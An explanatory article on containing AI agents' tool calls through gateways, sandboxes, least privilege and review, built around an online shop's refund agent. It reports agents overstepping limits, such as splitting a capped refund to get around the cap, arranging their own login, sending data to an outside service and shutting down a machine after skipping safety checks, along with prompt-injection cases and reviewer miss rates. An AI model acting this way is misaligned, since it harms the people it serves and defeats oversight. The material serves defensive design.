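# Containing AI agents' tool calls: gateways, sandboxes, bulkheads and circuit breakers

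## Agents, tool calls and side effects

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes its task. Without tools, a language model produces only text. It can write instructions for refunding a customer, but someone else has to open the payment system and issue the refund. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes that user as the model's hands, carrying out its suggested steps one by one.

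Tools let a model do more than produce text. A tool is a function, command or service that the model can request, such as a database search or a payment, and a tool call is one such request. A side effect is any lasting change that a call makes outside the model's own text, such as a deleted file or a sent email. The choice of tools therefore determines what an agent can do in the world. Stein (2026) illustrates this in *How are AI agents used?* with ChatGPT, which cannot open a user's Google Drive until the user enables a tool that can access it.

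Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from download counts, so the figures reflect which tools developers installed, not how often agents called them.

Containment means limiting what an agent can do, whatever it tries. Most of the methods are older than AI agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that agents read files, open network connections and start programs much as other software does, so engineers can contain them with mature tools.

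The example used throughout is an online shop whose customer service agent has three tools. One reads support tickets, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. Customers write the tickets, and the shop's staff give the agent its instructions.

### One tool call, step by step

The model itself never carries out an action. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the harness as the layer that supplies an agent's control logic, constraints and monitoring. The loop that developers build is the one set out in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. For a ticket about a broken kettle, it runs like this:

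1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the text of the ticket and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The refund tool accepts an order number and an amount.
2. The model writes a structured request. It names the order-lookup tool and fills in order number 5512.
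3. The harness reads the request and runs the lookup in the shop's database. The model never receives the code that does this.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. Order 5512 was a kettle that cost $40.
5. The model chooses again. It may now request a refund of $40 on order 5512, which sends the harness back to step 3. When the model writes a final reply instead of a request, the loop ends.

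Containment acts mainly at step 3. A request for a refund is only text until the harness carries it out, so the harness can refuse it, change it or hold it for a person to approve.

Some tools bypass this arrangement. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and a developer's application usually receives notice of such a call after it has finished. The shop's harness could not stop individual calls, so the shop would have to decide in advance whether to switch the tool on.

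### The Model Context Protocol

Developers at first wrote separate connecting code for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces much of that code with a common standard. In the MCP specification, the "host" is the application that contains the model, a "server" is a program that offers tools to it, and a "client" inside the host handles the connection to the server. If a payment company publishes an MCP server with a refund tool, any shop whose agent supports the standard can connect to it.

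In the Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), the client first asks the server for a list of its tools, with their descriptions and schemas. The client then sends a call with a tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. The specification requires servers to check all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends that a human be able to deny a call.

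The standard has spread quickly. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version in July 2026, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory then listed over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day.

A shop that connects an outside server relies on someone else's description of what each tool does. Server authors can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that these labels are hints and enforce nothing, so a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients must therefore not rely on labels from untrusted servers. If a tool has no labels, the client should assume that it can change data, is destructive,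 is unsafe to repeat and contacts the outside world, though the post says clients vary in how strictly they do this.

### Three kinds of side effect

How much a wrong call matters depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. Looking up an order reads the shop's records without changing them. Marking a ticket as resolved changes a record, but staff can reopen the ticket. If the shop later adds an email tool and the agent sends one customer another customer's home address, nobody can undo the disclosure.

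A read-only call still carries some risk, since it can bring private data or hostile text into the model's context. For this reason, the March post treats risk as a property of the whole session. How dangerous an email search tool is depends on what else the agent can do. The tool is dangerous in an agent that also reads text from strangers and can send messages out.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the middle kind, changes that someone can undo, into two groups. Some actions can be reversed exactly, as when a person deletes a file that the agent has just created. Others can only be compensated for, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket but pays a fee. The paper classes a settled payment as irreversible, which makes the shop's refunds close to irreversible. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back but can't use the refund tool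 to take it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system responsible for the agent must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Even the resolved ticket fails the last condition if the ticket system has already notified the customer that the case is closed. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete command does not show that all the consequences of a mistake are within bounds.

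How common are irreversible actions? Two measurements give very different answers:

- Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and judged that 62.1% have no effect on the outside world and 21.5% are irreversible. These are draft labels. When Sufi went through a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were more severe.
- Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to review and revert.

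The figures are compatible because the first counts available tools and the second counts the calls agents made. The lower figure still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample. At that average rate, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would take an irreversible action in two out of five tasks, assuming it took no more than one in each.

### Where failures come from

Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. Technical faults belong on the same list, because a tool can do damage even when nobody intends harm and the model has reasoned well.

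User misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. An employee at the shop who wants to clear a backlog might tell the agent to refund every open ticket. The agent does so, and the shop refunds many customers who had only asked where their parcel was.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that no one asked for. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100 and a customer is owed $300. The agent might issue three $100 refunds, which satisfies the customer but defeats the purpose of the cap. More capable models do not necessarily remove this risk. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

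Outside attackers can attack the harness and the servers with conventional hacking. They can also target the model with prompt injection, in which the agent reads text and wrongly treats part of it as instructions. For example, a customer's ticket might include a sentence telling the agent to refund someone else's order. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker supplies material that the agent processes on another person's behalf. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's own user.

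Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because of how language models work. Security engineers often compare it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether from the shop or from a stranger. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever exist.

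He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use its tools, and to limit the tools with fixed rules outside the model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds while it processes a customer's ticket, since customers may ask for refunds but may not issue them. A workable compromise is to let the agent refund only orders that belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. An attacker could then still get an undeserved refund on their own order, but could not affect other customers' orders.

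Ordinary faults can cause harm even when nobody is acting maliciously. Suppose the payment service issues a $40 refund but confirms it so slowly that the harness times out and reports an error. The model requests the refund again, and the customer receives $80. The MCP specification recommends passing a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct its inputs and retry. This helps when the model has written a date in the wrong format, but it can lead the model to repeat a side effect when the first attempt has already succeeded.

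### Credentials, least privilege and blast radius

All of these failures can look the same to the payment company, which receives a valid refund request with a valid credential. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that the caller may act. The shop's harness can hold the payment key and use it for the model, so that the key never appears in the model's context. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the isolated environments where its agents run code. If a credential never enters the environment, no user, model or attacker can cause it to leak from there.

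Hiding the key from the agent does not limit what the agent can request with it. That limit comes from least privilege, the principle that each person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The order-lookup tool, for example, needs only read access to the order database. Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

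Least privilege reduces the blast radius, which is the most damage that one failure could cause. Suppose the shop's payment key permits refunds on any of the past year's 40,000 orders, which average $60 each. The blast radius is $2.4 million. If the shop restricts refunds to orders with an open ticket, with a ceiling of $100 per order and 20 orders an hour, a runaway agent can lose at most $2,000 an hour, or $16,000 if nobody notices for eight hours. The $100 ceiling has to apply to each order, not each call, or the agent could split a large refund into small ones as before.

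None of these limits makes a failure less likely. Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown as agents gain abilities and access.

### Five ways to limit the damage

Five patterns recur in published designs, and each suits some failures better than others:

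- A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that allows, refuses, changes or records each call, so it can stop a forbidden refund whether a user, the model or an attacker prompted it.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and system functions available to code, and it mainly addresses harmful commands that come from the model's own misbehaviour or from injected text.
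- A bulkhead divides resources or permissions so that a failure in one part cannot use up or reach the others, which helps against attackers who capture one tool and against faults that would otherwise exhaust a shared service.
- A circuit breaker stops calls to a tool after enough failures and later tests whether they can resume, and it chiefly addresses slow or broken tools and the repeated attempts that make them worse.
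- An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, about how a piece of software was made or what it contains, and it addresses attackers who tamper with a tool before the agent ever calls it.

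## Why limit what an agent can do, and not only supervise it

Restrictions take work to set up, and they sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful. The alternative is supervision: give the agent broad access and rely on its training, an automatic reviewer or a person to stop wrong actions. Anthropic uses both, but in its May 2026 account of containing Claude it advises designers to restrict the agent's environment first and steer the model second. The argument for that order has four steps:

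1. Training, instructions and automatic reviewers change what a model tends to do, but some failures remain.
2. People who must approve many requests stop checking them carefully.
3. The more an agent can access, the more damage each remaining failure can do.
4. Some limits must therefore hold whatever the model or its user is trying to do.

### Training and automatic reviewers leave some failures

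On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the rate rose to 5–6%. Repeated attempts alone could produce a rate that high, because an attacker with an independent 0.1% chance on each of 100 attempts would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time.

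Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three later Claude models with an automatic reviewer switched on. But the attacks had targeted Opus 4.7, so the test is weak evidence of how the newer models would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

Agents also go wrong when nobody attacks them. They may take overeager actions, which are steps meant to help that the user would not have approved. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions. That figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be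 anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A stricter setting would catch more overeager actions but also block more harmless ones. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

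A better reviewer does not help if nobody has said what the agent may do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on requests such as an instruction to delete old files that did not say whose. The reviewers approved 54–93% of the actions that fell outside the intended scope, and stronger models did not reliably do better. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. When the researchers stated the rules, the reviewers approved only 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions. The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, so the reviewers probably make fewer of these mistakes in everyday use.

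### People approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. But in an experiment that Anthropic reported in August, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since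 most testers approved the command even early in a session.

Permission prompts can also leave out information users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, with some overlap, users had let the agent act without asking.

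Clearer wording does not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. It described 18 proposed actions in plain language, and seven of them went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. A group that wrote its own rules in advance blocked only about 40%, because most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and they usually said yes when it did.

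### More access makes each failure costlier

By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. The company says it would have refused to do so a year earlier. Greater reliability can encourage companies to give agents more access, and the added damage an agent could do with that access can outweigh the gain in reliability.

Suppose the shop's agent makes one wrong refund in every 1,000 tasks, and each refund is capped at $100. The average loss is at most 10 cents per task. A new model makes one wrong refund in every 10,000 tasks, so the shop raises the cap to $5,000. The agent is now ten times as reliable, but the average loss could reach 50 cents per task, and the largest possible loss from a single refund is 50 times as high.

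This step of the argument assumes that organisations extend agents' access as models improve. The shop could keep the old ceiling, but Anthropic's experience and Stein's figures on tools both suggest that organisations do extend access. Agents also tend to use the access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

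### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, adding a second with the same miss rate reduces the share that both miss to 2.9% (17% of 17%) only if their errors are independent. This means that the second reviewer does no worse on the actions the first one missed than on any others.

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first reviewer lets 170 through. If the second misses 17% of those, 29 get past both. But the 170 are probably harder to catch. If the second reviewer misses half of them, 85 get through, and if it misses exactly the same actions as the first, all 170 do.

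*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) tested reviewers on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI reviewers each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. When an AI reviewer was paired with a set of fixed rules, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors, although the rules alone missed 13.4%.

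One likely reason is that language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Fixed rules use no model and only check for patterns in the text of an action. But they have gaps too, and missed 52.9% of the cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not cover. Yang's tests included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and did not establish that the errors of rules and reviewers are independent.

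A human is also a weak second layer. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. They refused six, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

### Limits that do not depend on intent

Sometimes every supervisor fails for the same reason. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

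Anthropic's model-level defences assume that a user's instructions reflect what the user wants, and in this case the user had entered the instructions. The company argues that a human contractor would have done the same, but a careful one might have questioned sending credentials outside the company. The 25 runs repeated a single prompt, so they show how reliably that attack worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

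Nevertheless, a fixed limit that prevents the agent from reading the credentials or connecting to unknown addresses would stop the attack in this exercise, no matter who gave the instruction or why. Such limits are software, so they can contain mistakes. Not every action needs one. The shop can tolerate a reviewer that misses 17% of wrongly closed tickets, because staff can reopen them, but it cannot tolerate one that misses 17% of attempts to empty its payment account.

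### Microsoft's case for restricting the environment

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in services on Microsoft's cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). After a year of operating it, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft described in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) four incidents that had changed its design. None involved an attacker:

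- The agent's access token expired, and it arranged a new login for itself, although only the harness was supposed to supply credentials.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public service that extracts text.
- It found a customer's secret in a code repository and saved it to its memory, with a note never to use it.
- It shut down a virtual machine after only three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had become unavailable and a similar shutdown had been safe before.

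In the screenshot incident, the agent's instructions forbade sending the data out, but the network allowed it. Mehta and Agarwal conclude that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits. The team therefore moved its controls to places the agent cannot inspect or change.

Microsoft's engineers still think human review is right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They object to requiring it for every meaningful action, because a person would then still be operating the system one click at a time. For now, their agent can read freely, needs approval to change anything and cannot delete. They are building a separate reviewer that would let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the evidence supporting the change. They call this the least settled part of the design.

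Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, also reserve human approval for critical or irreversible actions. This fits the evidence on fatigue because it makes requests rare. At the rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a person would see about eight requests per 1,000 calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that, beyond some point, sending more actions for review makes the system less safe. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

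### Objections

Limits make agents less useful, though how much less varies widely. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict controls on files, network access and system privileges. The controls reduced success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised costs by 16% to 167%.

Much of this loss was avoidable in principle. The researchers showed that 82 of the 89 tasks remained solvable under the controls. The other seven can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so the worst-affected agents mostly failed at tasks that were still possible. No one explained the limits to the agents, so they discovered them only when something failed. Stating limits in advance might help. When Yang and colleagues told agents the permitted scope, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

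Tighter limits are also harder to get right. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared fixed permissions for each department of an invented company with permissions that a classifier chose for each task. The fixed permissions removed 27.9% of the agents' excess access, weighted by risk, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set for practical use.

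However, supervision also takes time, because someone has to approve each request. A tight boundary can make up for some of its drawbacks by letting the agent work unattended. Anthropic found that sandboxing removed most of Claude Code's permission prompts.

**A boundary lets through every permitted action, harmful or not.** Some of the worst containment failures have happened through permitted channels. Microsoft's agent had permission to shut down the virtual machine, and only judgement about the missing checks could have shown that it shouldn't. Narrower permissions help only up to a point, because the shop can't write a rule that identifies every undeserved refund.

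Supervisors have trouble with the same distinction. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that a user had requested and auto mode allowed. One also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. In both cases, a trial run in a sandbox revealed enough to block the command. Supervisors therefore still need to judge individual actions, and the boundary limits the loss when they are wrong.

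**Better-aligned models might need fewer limits.** The evidence that models are improving is strong. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, even with no automatic reviewer. Mehta and Agarwal accept that better models should be able to do more without human review. They argue, however, that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that each mistake can do just as much damage, depending on what the agent can reach and whose authority it has. Better alignment also cannot supply a rule that nobody has stated, such as whose files the agent may delete.

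## Gateways that check every tool call

The shop has to enforce its refund limits outside the model, because text in a ticket might cause the model to ignore them. A gateway, the program between an agent and its tools, can apply the limits to each call regardless of the model's input.

The idea dates back at least to 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's view that the main unsolved danger was a malicious user who already had legitimate access, since an outer barrier doesn't stop someone inside it. An agent that has read a ticket containing malicious instructions poses much the same danger, because it has valid access and an attacker may be controlling it.

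The panel recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Every access goes through it, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Commercial systems of the time did not meet these conditions. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction, even when it was acting for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because nobody could fully test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

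### How agent gateways measure up

Whether every call passes through the gateway depends on the environment the agent runs in. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes an arrangement that comes close to ensuring this. In his account, the agent runs in a closed environment whose only opening is the gateway. The environment blocks all other network traffic, so the agent cannot contact the payment company directly. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and works on the kind of product he recommends.

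Other gateways depend on the agent's own software to send them calls, so they miss any call that takes another route. Even a gateway that receives every call may miss much of what a call does. *Kairos* (2026) points out that checkers at this layer receive only the actions an agent declares. If the shop gave its agent a tool for running Python scripts, the gateway would receive one request to run a script, but the script could then open files and network connections, which the shop would need a sandbox to control.

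Keeping the rules outside the agent does much to prevent tampering, but the code around the rules can still be weak. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a checker whose policy the agent may not change, but enforces this with a Python feature that arbitrary Python code running in the same process could bypass. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) assesses its own gate against Anderson's conditions and reports that the gate is only partly tamper-proof. The part of the gate small enough to verify is a text matcher, which an adversary can evade.

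Agent gateways fall furthest short of Anderson's standard on verification. Agenra's core has machine-checked proofs, which most gateways lack. Its users must still trust the compiler, the Python code that passes calls to the core, and the shop's own descriptions of what each tool does. Anderson counted all the hardware and software that implement the checks as part of the mechanism. By that definition, few agent gateways are likely to meet his standard, even when the component that applies the rules is small.

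### A refund's path through the gateway

Suppose the model requests the $40 refund on order 5512. In a full gateway, the call goes through six steps:

1. The gateway identifies the agent and the person it is working for.
2. It checks the tool and the arguments against the shop's rules. The amount is under the $100 limit, so the call may proceed.
3. It attaches the payment key.
4. It sends the call to the payment company and waits for the result.
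5. It inspects the result, removes anything the agent should not receive and returns the rest.
6. It records the request, the decision and the outcome.

Identity has to come from a source that the model does not write. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* separates this kind of input from what the model supplies. A customer's membership tier, for instance, arrives in a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity in an order comes from the model and may be wrong. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) have the platform attach the agent's own identity to each call, because an agent that could choose its identity could also choose a looser set of rules.

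A gateway can apply its rules before the model proposes a call. When an agent requests the list of tools, Amazon's gateway leaves out any that its rules would never allow, so the model doesn't propose pointless calls. But Millstone and colleagues warn that if a hidden tool still accepts calls, the gateway must check them.

With a gateway, the payment key moves from the harness to the gateway, which adds it to a call only after approving the call. A fault in the harness therefore cannot expose the key. Liu (2026), a product manager at the software company Docker, recommends keeping secrets from the MCP servers as well, in *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories*. But the gateway then holds the keys to many tools, and anyone who took it over could use them all. Millstone and colleagues exclude a compromised gateway from the threats they consider.

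**Inspecting results** limits what reaches the model. An order lookup might return the customer's home address and phone number when the agent needs only the item and its price. The gateway can drop the address and phone fields by name. Free text is harder to filter because the gateway has to recognise a secret or a hostile instruction among ordinary sentences. Millstone and colleagues describe such masking as best effort. The shop also can't remove the text of a ticket, because the agent must read it to do its job.

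Millstone and colleagues of the data company Redpanda tested a simplified version of their production gateway with four models and imitations of the workplace systems Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden action went through. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents that had only instructions and 0.2% for agents behind the gateway. The reduction was smaller, 41.2 percentage points, when the researchers gave each group of related trials equal weight.

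The gateway also stopped some useful work, reducing the share of permitted tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. But many of the completions without the gateway also exposed something they should not have. With the gateway, the share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

Removing a value from the results did not always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a protected value that had never entered its context and included the exact value in its final answer. The tests also left out human approval, rules about earlier calls and the controls on changes that the company uses in production, so they are better evidence about protecting data than about preventing bad refunds.

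The log matters most after something goes wrong. In one case Liu describes, an engineer installed an MCP server that nobody had reviewed. Three weeks later the company's security team discovered a leak of source code and keys, but without a log it could not work out what had happened or when. A gateway with a list of approved servers would have blocked the connection, though such a list alone does not show who built a server or whether someone has altered it.

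### Refusal by default

A gateway needs a default for calls that no rule covers. If it allows them, the operator has to foresee every dangerous call, and missing one can cause a loss. It is safer to refuse them and have the operator list the useful calls, because leaving one off the list only causes an inconvenience.

Amazon's gateway blocks tool calls by default. A call goes through only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so a carelessly added permission cannot override an existing prohibition. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that a gateway whose policy engine contains no rules blocks every call.

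The same choice arises when the gateway itself breaks. A gateway "fails closed" if a fault stops calls and "fails open" if a fault lets them through unchecked. Millstone and colleagues block calls whenever their gateway cannot establish an identity, load the rules or evaluate them. With this design, a gateway outage at the shop halts refunds. Customers have to wait, but that is usually better than letting any refund through.

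Failing closed does not prevent a second payment if the gateway crashes after the payment company has paid the $40 but before the result gets back. The harness receives an error, as it did when the payment service was slow, and the model may request the payment again. To block that request, the gateway needs a record that it already sent the first one.

A gateway can also be configured to block nothing. AWS, for example, offers a mode that only logs what the rules would have decided. This is a sensible way to try out new rules, but the gateway provides no protection until someone turns on enforcement.

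### Fixed rules: Amazon's Cedar

AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents, and its rule-checking service is called AgentCore Policy. The service moved to general release in March 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that customers can set rules without changing their agents' code. They write its rules in Cedar, a language that Amazon designed for deciding who may do what. The shop's refund limit, with amounts in whole dollars, would look roughly like this:

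```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request. This rule doesn't specify a principal or resource, so it permits any caller to issue refunds of up to $100. A real rule would also name the refund agent.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of past requests. These restrictions make decisions quick and repeatable, and they also allow software to analyse the rules mathematically before anyone relies on them. AWS gives two examples of mistakes that people easily miss:

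- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because prohibitions win, gold customers can get no refunds at all.
- A bulk discount excludes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exclusion so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

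The analysis cannot check whether a rule matches what the shop wants. AgentCore also lets staff describe a rule in ordinary English, which a language model translates into Cedar. If the staff asked for a limit of $100 and the model wrote $1,000, the rule would still be consistent, so someone at the shop has to read the translated rule.

Brooker argues that fixed rules support exact statements about the worst outcome. If a gateway limits each refund to the purchase price and allows one refund per order, the shop can calculate its largest possible loss without considering what a prompt injection might make the model do. This is the strongest reason to use a gateway. But the Cedar rule he prints checks only the caller's username and whether the amount is under $500. To enforce the two limits, the gateway would need to know the order's price and whether anyone has already refunded it, and the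 shop's refund request contains neither fact.

### Scanning calls for known attacks

Some gateways look for suspicious content instead of applying a shop's own rules. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts calls inside the software library that connects an application to a model. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies any rules the developer has written. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway signs each log entry and links it to the one before, so later changes to the log are detectable.

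The researchers tested AEGIS on 48 attacks in seven categories, drawn from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. It wrongly flagged six (1.2%) of 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

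An error rate of 1.2% per call can still be a nuisance. An agent that made 50 calls per task would hit at least one error in 45% of its tasks if errors were random. But all six errors in this test involved the same kind of legitimate database query, which asked for records meeting either one condition or another and so resembled a common attack. A shop might therefore see no false alarms or many, depending on how often its agent writes such queries.

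The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yuan and colleagues chose attacks of known types for a system that looks for known types, and nobody adapted an attack after seeing how AEGIS worked. The timing test ran the gateway on the local machine, so it didn't include the delay of a distant server or of a person reviewing the call. AEGIS also isn't designed to check calls that bypass the library. Most importantly, scanning for suspicious text doesn't catch harmful calls that look ordinary, such as a request to refund $90 to the wrong customer.

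### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A model-based judge can consider whether a refund makes sense given the ticket, which a fixed rule cannot do. However, the judge may be wrong, may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection, and may decide the same case differently on another day.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, compared the two approaches on recorded runs by coding agents, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without. Tether applies fixed rules to what a command actually does, which it finds out by trying the command in an isolated copy of the system. The judge was Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers tested it with its usual instructions and again with Tether's rules written into them. Their two benchmarks gave rather different results:

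| | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's rules | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Overall, Tether caught every attack and blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, while auto mode with its usual instructions caught 91.6% of attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. Most of the gap comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the judge came close to Tether on attacks, and once it had the rules it blocked fewer harmless runs. Even with the rules, the judge sometimes allowed connections to addresses that were not on the permitted list, and its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

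The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background programs or database operations that Tether could not follow. They also left out attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges, which a fixed rule cannot stop. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and adjusted the permissions for each task from its description. Every user of such a system would have to do the same work.

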